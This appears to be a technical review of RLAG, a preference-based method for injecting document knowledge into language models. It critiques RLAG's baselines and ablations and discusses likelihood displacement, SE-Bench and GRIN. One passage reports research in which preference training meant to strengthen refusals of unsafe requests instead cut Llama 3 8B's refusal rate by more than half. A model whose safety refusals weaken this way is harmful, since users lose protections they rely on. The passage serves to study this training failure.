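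This weakens the medical result more than the small lead does. Training on thousands of exam questions can teach a model how exam options are worded, which raises its cloze score without teaching it any medicine. SFT benefits from this too, and RLAG's naive term pushes down the option scores that the test compares. The researchers do not report the trained models' accuracy under ordinary prompting, so it is unknown whether RLAG would raise or lower the 52.4 per cent.

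The exam is also a poor test of stored facts. Thapa and colleagues trained a classifier to separate questions that need multi-step reasoning from those that need only recall, and it classed 833 of the 1,273 questions as reasoning questions. The classifier agreed with expert labels 81 per cent of the time, so the split is approximate. Textbook passages can supply the facts for a reasoning question, but not the inference from a patient's symptoms to a diagnosis.

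### The passages for law and medicine

Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) released 1,195 questions from past bar exams in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, the same number as in RLAG's training, validation and test sets combined. Law students matched each question with a passage that supports the correct answer, and the annotation took about six months. RLAG therefore had human help on this task, since a person chose each passage with the correct answer in mind.

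On the same 1,195 questions, the best of five standard search methods placed the annotated passage among its top ten results only 3.3 per cent of the time. Other passages can state the same legal rule, so this figure understates how useful the search results were, but a developer without annotations would probably get a weaker result than the one in the table. The questions are also old and public, and Zheng and colleagues warn that they appear in MMLU's auxiliary training data, so the models may have seen them before these experiments.

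Nie and colleagues tested the effect of search quality only in medicine. They compared BM25, a standard keyword search, with their main search method, which combined keyword search and embeddings.

| Model | Combined search, 3 passages (%) | BM25, 5 passages (%) | BM25, 10 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.8 | 34.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 29.4 | 27.7 | 28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.7 | 28.6 | 29.5 |

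The RLAG paper concludes that the method is robust to imperfect search. The results could also mean that the content of the passages hardly matters on this task. A run with randomly chosen passages would distinguish the two explanations. With BM25 and five passages, RLAG loses its lead on Qwen2, scoring 27.7, the same as plain SFT.

### Why current events might be different

The gain on current events is too large to dismiss, but the baselines on this task were very weak. CPT trained on each passage only five times, while RLAG trained on an average passage roughly 20 to 125 times.

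CPT also made very few weight updates. The researchers cut the text into about 200 chunks of 256 tokens and used batches of 128, which gives two updates per pass and ten in total, against 60 for RLAG and about 50 for SFT. Compared with the untrained models, the three CPT models answered one fewer, three more and one fewer questions correctly, which suggests that training had barely changed them. On this task, RLAG was therefore compared with a CPT run that had hardly started, and CPT followed by SFT has the same problem.

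Experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that five exposures are too few for CPT, but that repeating the original documents more often adds only a few points. The comparison is loose because their documents were harder than the Wikipedia text about the Olympics used for RLAG. Still, RLAG raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by almost 25 points, and repetition alone may not explain all of that gain.

The training questions are another possible explanation. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 1,631 questions covering every five-line segment of the collection, or one for every 32 tokens. The researchers then sampled the test questions evenly across the events. A typical test question therefore has training questions about the same event, and sometimes probably about the same sentence. The researchers filtered out overlapping questions for astronomy but do not mention doing so here.

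SFT trained on the same questions with the correct answers and gained only 2 to 7 points. It should have gained much more if the training questions simply gave away the test answers, so the overlap probably helps RLAG in another way. The training questions cover the text so densely that they retrieve nearly all of it, including the passages behind the test questions, so the model trains on every tested fact many times. On law, RLAG trains only on the passages attached to its training questions, so the rule behind a test question is included only if a training question also relies on it. This may be why the gains on law are so much smaller.

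That would make RLAG a reasonable way to memorise a small collection that a developer can cover with questions. The experiment gives little evidence about how it would work on collections of millions of tokens with one question for every few thousand tokens.

### Explanations

Models trained with CPT and SFT often gave the right answer but explained it badly, a problem RLAG mostly avoided. On medicine, GPT-4 Turbo accepted the explanations for 95 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers before this training, 93 per cent after RLAG and 75 per cent after CPT and SFT. The SFT targets are answers without reasons, so the explanations may have worsened more because the models learned to answer briefly than because they lost knowledge. RLAG's win rate on this task was also 5.0 to 7.2 points higher than the other methods' at every sampling temperature Nie and colleagues tried.

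The size of this advantage depends on the judge. Grok-3 accepted 92 per cent of the explanations after CPT and SFT, and 97 per cent after RLAG. After SFT, Qwen2 answered 37 law questions correctly. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 23 of the explanations, and Grok-3 accepted 36.

On law, Llama 3.1 8B's explanations also scored worse after RLAG than before training. The untrained model answered 46 questions correctly, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted 45 of its explanations. After RLAG, the model answered 49 correctly, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted 42. Grok-3 accepted 46 explanations before RLAG and 45 after. These differences are small enough to be noise, as is the three-question gain in accuracy.

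The researchers also recruited 12 volunteers over social media to judge 500 explanations of medical answers by Llama 3.1 8B, 100 from each version of the model. The volunteers were paid 5 yuan per explanation to judge whether it supported the answer, was medically accurate and agreed with the model's original choice. Nie and colleagues report that the RLAG model's explanations did well. They do not mention any medical training among the volunteers, who could check the facts with any tools they had. With 100 explanations per version, an acceptance rate near 80 per cent has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the panel could detect only large differences.

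### Computing time

RLAG usually needs several times as much computing as the baselines. For Llama 3.1 8B, the GPU hours were:

| Task | SFT | CPT | CPT+SFT | RLAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 4 | 10 | 34 |
| Law | 1 | 27 | 28 | 9 |
| Astronomy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Current events | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 8 |

Law is the exception because CPT processed 93.1 million tokens twice, while RLAG processed only the passages attached to its questions. RLAG took less time because it used selected text, which other methods could do too. Passages in this collection average about 130 tokens, so one for each of the 954 training questions would total roughly 125,000 tokens. At the speed of the CPT run, training on them five times with CPT would take about five minutes of GPU time.

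On current events, RLAG used 8 GPU hours and CPT used 20 minutes. A fairer comparison would give each method the same amount of compute, similar to the equal-token control that Kou and colleagues ran for SFT.

### Missing comparisons

The most obvious gap is that Nie and colleagues do not report any model's accuracy with the retrieved passages in its prompt. RLAG trains the closed-book model to imitate the open-book one, so readers need this number to judge how much of the available improvement the training captured. Measuring it would have taken little extra work, because the training program already scores every training question with the passages in the prompt. The available improvement on the bar exam questions is probably large, since in Zheng and colleagues' tests the annotated passage raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B, from 37.8 to 57.4 per cent.

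The researchers' ablations changed the clipping, the weights, the margin and the source of the preferred answer, but none removed the answer terms. A run with only the document term would show whether the preference part of the loss adds anything. Because the document term is CPT on selected passages, this run would also test CPT with the repetition the baseline lacked on current events. If it came close to 54.9 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, most of the method's complexity would be unnecessary.

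The experiments also lack a standard preference baseline, such as DPO or SimPO trained on the same pairs of answers with both answers scored closed-book. They have no distillation baseline either, which would train the closed-book model on the open-book model's whole distribution over answers instead of its single top choice. The SFT and CPT baselines used no paraphrases or other rewritten text.

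The researchers tested the trained models only without documents, so they did not check their prediction that the training also improves answers when the model is given documents. That untested case is the relevant one for a developer who plans to keep a search system running.

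## Where preference-style injection overfits

The RLAG loss can fall without the model learning what the documents say. The model can fit the training answers but miss the facts behind them. It can also lower the loss without learning anything, by continuing to make the naive answer less probable. Or it can memorise the training passages so closely that it gets worse at other questions. Nie and colleagues' four ablations, which each remove or change one part of the method, give some evidence about the answer terms of the loss and almost none about memorised passages.

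### The four ablations

All four runs used Llama 3.1 8B. The first removed reward clipping, the second kept the weights $\beta_z$ and $\beta$ fixed, the third set the margin to zero, and the fourth used the answer key as $y_w$ instead of the option the model picks when given the passages. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the win rate (right answer, well explained) with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

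| Version | Medicine (%) | Law (%) | Astronomy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 / 26.2 | 39.3 / 38.5 | 46.7 / 45.4 |
| Full RLAG | 34.8 / 32.4 | 41.9 / 35.9 | 51.3 / 45.4 |
| No clipping | 30.5 / 24.1 | 35.0 / 27.4 | 52.0 / 48.0 |
| Fixed weights | 32.9 / 29.5 | 32.5 / 22.2 | 48.7 / 46.1 |
| No margin | 32.1 / 29.1 | 36.8 / 28.2 | 48.7 / 46.1 |
| Answer key as $y_w$ | 31.0 / 4.2 | 35.0 / 29.1 | 49.3 / 46.7 |

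Without clipping, accuracy fell by 4.3 points in medicine and 6.9 in law. The paper's text gives 7.9 for law, which doesn't match its own figures. In astronomy, the model without clipping got one more question right. Nie and colleagues conclude that clipping matters most. That is true of medical accuracy, but in law, fixing the weights lowered accuracy more than removing clipping did.

The comparison favours the full method because its accuracy is the best result of a grid search, while each ablation is a single run. Some of every drop therefore probably comes from the search. The no-margin run gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. In law and astronomy, the margin dropped only from 0.8 to 0. In the worked training step from earlier, this lowers the gradient weight from 0.83 to 0.68 when the two answers differ and from 0.98 to 0.95 when they agree. AdamW cancels most of a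 change in overall scale, so training should have gone almost the same way. Yet the model got six fewer law questions and four fewer astronomy questions right. If gaps of that size are ordinary variation between runs, the eight law questions lost without clipping are weak evidence, though the 55 medical questions lost are much stronger evidence.

The fixed-weight run probably did badly because of questions where the passages confirm the model's closed-book answer. With $\beta$ fixed above zero, the naive term still lowers that answer's closed-book probability. For example, a model that correctly picks "Google DeepMind" both with and without the AlphaFold snippet would become less likely to give that answer without it.

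### Right answers without reasons

Using the answer key as $y_w$ guarantees that the preferred answer is correct, and medical accuracy stayed above the untrained model's, at 31.0 per cent. But the model could explain few of the answers it got right. Of its explanations for about 395 correct answers, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 54 and Grok-3 accepted 68.

Nie and colleagues print three of the failures. In one, a patient has a high fever after a trip to India and ring-shaped bodies in the red blood cells, which point to malaria. The model picked an answer, but when asked to explain it, replied that it could not provide a diagnosis. On a question about the nerve block in childbirth, it called its own answer wrong and added that the options did not include the right one. It also rejected all the options in a question about joint pain, and the reply ended in a fragment of data formatting. After normal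 RLAG training, the model explained the nerve question well, naming the pudendal nerve and giving reasons why each of the other four options was wrong. However, it confused the nerve with the ischial spine, the bony point that the anaesthetist feels for.

Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that a model given the answers learns them without learning to reason. That may be part of the cause, but the explanations did not collapse in law or astronomy, where GPT-4 Turbo accepted 83 and 95 per cent of them. The margin may also matter, because medicine was the only one of these tasks with a margin of 8, which keeps the answer terms at full strength throughout training. The answer key may matter too, because it switches those terms on more often. The untrained model picks the wrong option for 72 per cent of medical test questions, and if the training questions are similar, the key disagrees with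 its closed-book pick about that often. The naive term then makes the model's pick less likely on most questions.

This could explain why the model rejected the options. As the naive term lowers the probability of one top option after another, some of that probability moves to text outside the list. The accuracy test cannot detect this, because it only ranks the options against each other. The researchers showed the model its top-scoring option as its own earlier answer and asked it to explain the choice. A model that now gives every option a low probability might well reply that the answer was wrong. The researchers did not test this explanation, which they could have done by combining the answer key with a margin of 0.8.

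### A term with no lower bound

Without clipping, RLAG can always lower its loss a little more by reducing $A_l$, the naive answer's average log-probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that a model can satisfy the DPO loss trivially by sending the dispreferred answer's probability to zero. It also shows that the gradient contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, which is 1,000 when that probability is 0.001.

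That factor is the gradient with respect to the probability. The gradient with respect to the network's raw scores stays bounded but doesn't shrink. In the worked example with a margin of 8, it starts at about 0.32 and rises towards 0.5, while the gradients from the other two terms shrink. Nie and colleagues also cap the total size of the gradient, so as the naive term's share grows, less of each step is left for the documents.

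Nie and colleagues' plots of the two rewards during training seem to show this. They report that without clipping, the naive reward $r_l=\beta A_l$ "rapidly increases" as the model diverges, while the reward $r_w$ for the passages and the augmented answer hardly grows and validation accuracy barely improves. With clipping, $r_w$ is higher and validation accuracy stays ahead. By "increases" they almost certainly mean that $r_l$ became more negative, since a rise in this negative number would mean that the naive answer became more probable, the opposite of what the loss rewards. Clipping could also only stop $r_l$ from falling, not from rising.

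The ablation removed both thresholds at once, so it can't show which one matters. The explanation in terms of $r_l$ is plausible, but part of the benefit could come from $\epsilon_1$, the threshold for the open-book answer.

### When the preferred answer loses probability too

Preference losses can make the preferred answer less probable along with the rejected one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed-book model gives the correct answer, "Google DeepMind", a probability of 0.35 and the wrong answer, "OpenAI", 0.40. Training to prefer the first brings them to 0.20 and 0.02. The simple loss $-\log\sigma(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x))$ falls from 0.76 to 0.10, even though the correct answer has lost almost half its probability and the share of all other texts has risen from 0.25 to 0.78.

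Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used the name *likelihood displacement* for cases where training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred answers. It is benign if the probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" shows that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer. Its experiments used a single prompt and one-token answers, after a round of SFT on the preferred tokens. The largest drop came when Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", and the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. This was benign because the probability went to other spellings of "yes". But when OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and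 that of "Yes" rose.

#### Why it happens

A language model computes a token's score as the inner product of two vectors, one for the token, $W_y$, and one for the context, $h$. A training step on a preference moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, which changes the score of every token $z$ in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle.$$

Suppose the vectors are single numbers measuring how negative a word is, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves $h$ by $1-2=-1$. The score of "Never" falls by 2, that of "No" falls by 1, and that of "Yes" rises by 1. "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but the model is now more likely to say "Yes".

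Real training also changes the token vectors, and Razin and colleagues include this in their theorem for a single training pair. They prove that the log-probability of a one-token preferred answer changes more negatively the larger the quantity

$$\langle W_{y_w},W_{y_l}\rangle+\sum_{z\neq y_w,y_l}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle.$$

The first part is large when the two answers have similar vectors. The second is large when tokens that the model already finds likely point in the same direction as the training step. For longer answers, the vectors $h$ matter too. Write $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of these vectors over the positions in each answer. Razin and colleagues measure similarity by

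$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

the centered hidden embedding similarity. They took groups of 512 training pairs with different CHES scores and trained a model on each group. The higher the scores, the more the preferred answers lost, and with the lowest scores they gained. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, an earlier proposal, did not predict the losses.

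Preference training can weaken the behaviour it is meant to strengthen. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For over 70 per cent of the requests, both answers in the pair were refusals. The training lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

#### Later experiments

Other papers report the same pattern in different settings. *DPO-Shift* (2025) measured it on test prompts as well as training prompts, so it is not confined to memorised examples. In vision-language models, *ACPO* (2026) found that the preferred answer's reward under DPO rose briefly and then fell, and that the model met the preference margin mostly by suppressing both answers. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traced much of the drop to a few outlier tokens with very low probability, including in Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of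 the RLAG models.

In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that displacement is not always a defect. Good instruction following involves many styles and goals, they say, so a model has to spread its probability over more answers, and those it previously favoured lose some. To test this, they trained Mistral 7B with a variant of DPO that raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers or holds the other's. The model did better than with DPO on eight question-answering benchmarks but generally worse on instruction following, scoring 1130 on WildBench against 1137 to 1149 for DPO. The training data were general instructions, so the question-answering gain probably reflects better use of facts the model already had. Still, it suggests that displacement is more harmful for factual questions, which usually have one right answer. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for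 LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about mathematics, where DPO tends to lower performance and only a few responses are correct.

#### What this means for RLAG

Razin and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly to RLAG, because it assumes that both answers have the same prompt. RLAG is probably more exposed to the problem the theorem describes, because its loss omits the preferred answer's closed-book probability, which DPO's loss includes.

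In the malaria question, the correct answer is "Plasmodium falciparum" and one of the wrong options is "Plasmodium ovale". Suppose the model picks "Plasmodium ovale" without passages and "Plasmodium falciparum" with them. DPO compares the two answers under the same prompt, so the log-probability of the shared word "Plasmodium" cancels out, and training acts only on the second word. In RLAG it does not cancel, because one copy of the word comes after the passages and the other does not. The naive term therefore lowers the closed-book probability of "Plasmodium", the first word of both options. The model may then rank "Plasmodium falciparum" above "Plasmodium ovale" but still below "Dengue virus". Exam writers choose wrong options that resemble the right one, so such overlaps are probably common.

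Answer options also recur across questions. In the medical exam, the right drug for one patient is often a plausible wrong option for another. Razin and colleagues show that an answer loses more probability when it is preferred for one prompt and dispreferred for another.

Nie and colleagues do not report the closed-book probability of the right answer before and after training. Accuracy rose, so the right answer often became more likely relative to the other options, but its own probability may have fallen.

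### What limits the negative term

A margin can end the training on a pair or prolong it, depending on the loss. Liu and colleagues describe an early method, SLiC-HF, whose ranking loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr).$$

In SLiC-HF, the ranking loss and its gradient are zero once the preferred answer leads by $\delta$. It also adds an SFT term on a good answer, which keeps that answer's probability high. In SimPO and RLAG, the gradient shrinks as the lead grows but never reaches zero, and RLAG's margin of 8 delays this shrinking.

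DPO's reference model does not stop the probabilities of both answers from falling together. Its log-probabilities are constant during training, so they act as a separate margin for each pair in the loss. This margin affects when the gradient fades, but the loss still depends only on the gap between the two answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO with its reference model in all their main experiments. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) proved that a penalty on drifting from the reference can resist displacement only if it is lowest where an answer's probability is at least as high as under the reference. This condition has not been proven sufficient. A loss built on it, SquaredPO, showed less displacement than DPO and held up better under prolonged training, mostly in tests on one model and one dataset.

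*Rethinking DPO* puts a floor under the negative term. Its method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the dispreferred answer's probability in the loss with that of a mixture, $\alpha\pi_\theta+(1-\alpha)\pi_{\text{ref}}$. However far the model lowers $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, the mixture stays above $(1-\alpha)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$, so any further improvement has to come from the preferred answer. If training starts from the reference model and the loss falls at every step, it follows that

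$$\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\geq(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x).$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, the preferred answer can lose at most half its original probability. This guarantee holds only for a single pair, because with many pairs one step can help some and hurt others.

RLAG's clipping also sets a lower bound on the naive term, but without the same guarantee. After the clip takes effect, the remaining terms train the passages and the open-book answer, and the closed-book probability of $y_w$ can still rise or fall.

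Choosing the pairs carefully may work better than changing the loss. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of their refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term, although the SFT term also kept the rate from falling. When the two answer options are too alike, an RLAG developer could skip the answer terms and train only on the passages.

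### Fitting the passages too closely

The document term is not clipped, so it can keep raising the probability of passages the model already knows well. The ablations don't test whether this matters, because every run kept the document term. It could matter, since further training made models less accurate on facts in the plain fine-tuning studies described earlier. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that repeated updates with private documents can cause catastrophic forgetting and a decline in general ability.

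To measure this overfitting, the developer can set aside some passages from the same collection before training. If the average log-probability of the trained passages rises from −2.0 to −0.5 and that of the others stays at −2.0, the model has memorised particular texts. If both rise, it has learned something the two sets share, which may be only the style.

### Checks that reveal overfitting

Most of these problems don't show up in multiple-choice accuracy. Judged by accuracy alone, the medical run with the answer key would look like a 3.4-point improvement over the untrained model. The table lists four further checks.

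| Check | What it can reveal | Did Nie and colleagues run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded or reversed training questions | Memorised answers | No |
| Questions on passages that no training question retrieved | Better exam technique without new facts, or damage to nearby facts | Not separately |
| Requests to explain the answer | Answers without the knowledge behind them | Yes, except on current events |
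| General benchmarks | Loss of other abilities | No |

Rewording a training question tests whether the model learned the fact or just the wording. The RLAG test questions are new, which is a stricter test in one way, but Nie and colleagues do not report accuracy on the training questions, so readers cannot tell how much it drops on unseen ones. Bhushan and colleagues observed that fine-tuned models may only memorise their training data unless developers vary it systematically, and RLAG adds no rewritten questions or documents.

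To test the model on unused passages, the developer removes some documents from the search index before training and writes questions about them. RLAG can't have taught the model these facts, so any gain comes from something else, such as familiarity with the way exam options are worded. If accuracy falls below the untrained model's, training damaged what the model knew. The law task comes closest to this test because most of its collection never enters training, but Nie and colleagues did not separate test questions by whether the supporting passage had appeared in training. In medicine, such a test would show how much of RLAG's 7.2-point gain comes from the textbooks.

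Asking models to explain their answers revealed the worst failure in the ablations. But the researchers asked only about correct answers, so a model that confidently defends wrong ones would pass this test.

None of the RLAG experiments measured general ability. The 152 astronomy questions come from MMLU, but they were a training target, so scores on them don't measure performance on the rest of the benchmark. This omission matters because, in the comparison by Kou and colleagues, plain SFT raised the models' document accuracy while cutting their general scores by as much as half.

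Tracking the closed-book probability of the right answer would also help. The RLAG training program already scores every option without the passages, so a developer with an answer key for a few hundred validation questions could record that score with almost no extra computation. The developer could also add up the probabilities of all the options, before dividing by length, to check whether training is moving probability to answers outside the list. If accuracy rose while that total fell, that would be a sign of displacement.

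## Preference and reinforcement learning with the document removed

RLAG trains the model to prefer an answer while the documents are still in the prompt, so its loss does not directly raise the probability of that answer when the prompt contains only the question. In the alternative, the model writes an answer with the document in its prompt, and the training program then removes the document and trains the model to give the same answer to the question alone.

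Removing the document matters because the push on a token shrinks as its probability approaches one, as with RLAG's augmented term. If the answer is a name the model has never seen, the model can copy it from the document with a probability of perhaps 0.99, which leaves a push of 0.01. Without the document, the push is close to 1.

### An invented library

In *SE-BENCH*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this on facts that no model could know beforehand. They renamed 268 functions from NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, giving them nonsense names in an invented library called ZWC. For example, `numpy.mean` became `zwc.kocito`. The functions work as before, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the documentation to match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote simple programming tasks, and the researchers kept a task only if three other models all solved it with ordinary NumPy.

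Each of the 718 training tasks requires one function and includes that function's documentation. The 699 test tasks come without documentation, and 259 of them require one function while 440 require several. A program counts as correct if it passes every test case, computes its result with ZWC and does not import NumPy.

Qwen3-8B solved over 90 per cent of the test tasks with NumPy and none with ZWC. With the ZWC documentation in its prompt, it solved 85.3 per cent of the single-function tasks and 70.5 per cent of the others. A task counts as solved in these figures if any of 64 attempts succeeded. The scores in the next table are averages over five attempts, so they are not directly comparable with these figures.

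In every SFT and reinforcement learning run below, the model wrote its practice programs with the documentation in the prompt. During the weight updates, the researchers kept the documentation in the prompt for the "open" runs and removed it for the "closed" runs.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, one function (%) | Qwen3-8B, several (%) | Qwen3-1.7B, one function (%) | Qwen3-1.7B, several (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
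| Open SFT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed SFT | 39.6 | 11.6 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| Open reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed SFT, then reinforcement learning | 54.4 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Expel (notes in the prompt, no training) | 47.1 | 15.5 | 28.2 | 4.8 |

Open and closed SFT used the same programs, so the deletion alone explains the gap between 0 and 39.6. The pattern also held for a larger Qwen model and for Llama 3.2 3B, one of the three models in the RLAG experiments. Llama scored 42.2 per cent on single-function tasks after closed SFT and zero after open SFT.

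Closed SFT did better than open SFT even when Yuan and colleagues put the documentation back at test time, the format used in open training. Its advantage therefore doesn't come only from its training prompts looking like the test prompts.

The failed methods probably taught the model more than their scores of zero suggest. A program needs the exact nonsense name, so training could raise the probability of "kocito" from one in a hundred million to one in a hundred thousand and the model would still score zero.

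Even the successful runs left most of the library unlearned. Cutting the number of distinct questions lowered the final score, while changing the number of programs per question made little difference. Bhushan and colleagues found larger gains from varied answers, but their answers were prose, which can express one fact in many ways. When the model wrote its own training tasks from the documentation, closed SFT on those tasks reached 22.5 per cent on single functions, a little over half the score with the curated tasks.

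### Why reinforcement learning alone scored zero

The reinforcement learning runs used *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a method that researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question, the model samples a group of answers, called rollouts, and a program gives each one a reward $R_i$. GRPO turns the rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better each answer did than its group:

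$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R},$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward and $s_R$ its standard deviation. For each token, training then maximises

$$\min\bigl(\rho A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}.$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability before this round of updates. If an answer did better than its group, training raises the probability of its tokens. *PPO clipping*, which keeps ordinary reinforcement learning stable, removes the gradient once a token's probability has grown by the factor $1+\varepsilon$.

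To find which part of GRPO caused the failure, Yuan and colleagues started from a version that amounts to closed SFT, maximising the plain log-probability of correct programs and ignoring incorrect ones. They then restored the standard settings one at a time.

| Version, documentation removed | One function (%) | Several (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs only, no clipping | 51.0 | 9.4 |
| With a tenth of the learning rate | 31.7 | 1.4 |
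| With smaller batches | 31.7 | 0.2 |
| With PPO clipping | 0 | 0 |
| With GRPO's advantages | 0 | 0 |

PPO clipping suits a model that needs small corrections to things it can already do, but learning a new name takes a far larger change. With a typical $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token's probability can grow by about a fifth per round, so going from one in a million to one half would take about 72 rounds. RLAG's reward clipping is a different mechanism. It stops raising the probability of the open-book answer once the model is nearly certain of it, while PPO clipping stops raising a token's probability when it may still be close to zero.

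The advantages also do harm because they are negative for below-average programs, so training makes those programs less likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this erases weak new associations before they are established, but leave the exact mechanism open. Under the formula, a negative advantage can be much larger in size than the positive ones. If seven of eight programs are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.38 and the failed one has −2.65. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even though it could not have written any of the programs without the documentation.

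The collapse in the table's last row probably has a further cause. That version combined negative advantages with an unclipped log-probability, so the objective could improve without limit by making failed programs less likely. RLAG's naive term has the same weakness when Nie and colleagues remove its clipping. The collapse may therefore show that unbounded negative training damages a model, rather than that negative signals always prevent learning.

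Reinforcement learning after SFT raised Qwen3-8B from 39.6 to 54.4 per cent on single functions. Gemini 3 Flash classified the errors in 100 failed programs from each stage. The share of errors caused by calling a method that ZWC's arrays do not have, such as `.tolist()`, fell from 37 to 10 per cent. In one case, the model stopped calling a non-existent `sum()` method and used Python's own `sum` function. Wrong function names and wrong parameters did not become much rarer, so the model had learned to work around gaps in its memory without filling them.

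Some of the 15-point gain may reflect a poorly tuned SFT stage. The SFT-like version in the ablation reached 51.0 per cent with no second stage, only 3.4 points below the combined method. The gap was larger on tasks that need several functions, where the combined method scored 17.9 against 9.4.

### What SE-Bench implies for RLAG

RLAG's augmented term, which raises $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,Z_x)$, is open SFT. Open SFT scored zero for every model Yuan and colleagues tried, so the term is unlikely to store much by itself. Nie and colleagues rely on the document term for storage.

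SE-Bench provides no evidence about the document term, because none of its runs trained a model on the ZWC documentation as plain text, either alone or with open SFT. Such a run might have taught the model the function names, and the open-book term might then have helped it use them. SE-Bench also differs from RLAG's tests in that the model has to generate a name instead of ranking five options, and its facts were entirely new to the model. Yuan and colleagues list factual knowledge outside programming as an extension they have not tried.

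The most direct test would be to replace $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,Z_x)$ with $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ in RLAG's loss and change nothing else. The passages would still determine the preferred answer, but the model would have to learn to give it without them. SE-Bench also bears on Nie and colleagues' untested prediction that RLAG improves later answers when documents are present. In SE-Bench, the model trained without documentation used documentation better at test time than the model trained with it.

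### Adding the correct answer to the group

In SE-Bench, the rollouts came from a model that could read the documentation. Reinforcement learning on new facts has a more basic problem when the model has to answer from memory. Suppose a document says that Apple trades in New York under the ticker APL, but the model has learned the real ticker, AAPL. All eight sampled answers will probably be wrong. They will then get the same reward, so every advantage will be zero and the rewards won't push the model towards APL.

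*From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a three-stage method called GRIN. First, the model turns each sentence of a document into question-answer pairs and learns the answers through ordinary closed-book SFT. Then it reads whole documents and writes more varied questions with "golden" answers, which recall the relevant facts before stating a conclusion. The final stage, *Golden-GRPO*, is reinforcement learning on those questions, with the golden answer added to each group of sampled answers.

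The model samples eight answers without the document, and the golden answer makes nine. Golden-GRPO drops the division by $s_R$, so $A_i=R_i-\bar R$. If $y^\star$ is the golden answer and $A^\star$ its advantage, the objective for a question $q$ is, apart from averaging,

$$A^\star\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y^\star_t\mid q,\,y^\star_{<t})\;+\;\sum_{i,t}\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t})A_i\bigr).$$

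The first part is closed-book SFT on the golden answer with a weight that changes during training. The second is clipped GRPO on the model's own answers. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantages are:

| Sampled answers that are right | Golden answer | Each right sample | Each wrong sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | +0.89 | none | −0.11 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.44 | +0.44 | −0.56 |
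| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | none |

When the model cannot yet answer a question, the supervised gradient dominates. As the model begins to answer correctly, the weight on the golden answer falls, and training reinforces the model's own correct wordings in the same way. Training on that question stops when all eight samples are right. Ordinary SFT would keep pulling the model towards the target's exact wording, which is one way fine-tuned models become tied to their training format.

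Earlier methods also put outside answers into the group, but they multiply the gradient by a ratio. In LUFFY, this ratio is the token's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. If those probabilities are 0.001 and 0.9, the gradient shrinks by a factor of 900 where a large update would be most useful. Yuan and colleagues left a similar ratio out of their closed runs for the same reason.

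Hou and colleagues give a less convincing reason for dropping the division by $s_R$, which is that it shrinks advantages when rewards in a group vary widely. In the first row of the table, however, $s_R$ is 0.31, so dividing by it would raise the golden answer's advantage from 0.89 to 2.83. A more plausible benefit of dropping it is in groups where every answer fails. Wrong answers still get slightly different rewards, because the reward includes partial credit for correct formatting and for word overlap with the golden answer. Dividing by a tiny $s_R$ turns these differences into full-sized advantages, so training strongly reinforces wording that has little to do with the fact.

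#### Results on new and overwritten facts

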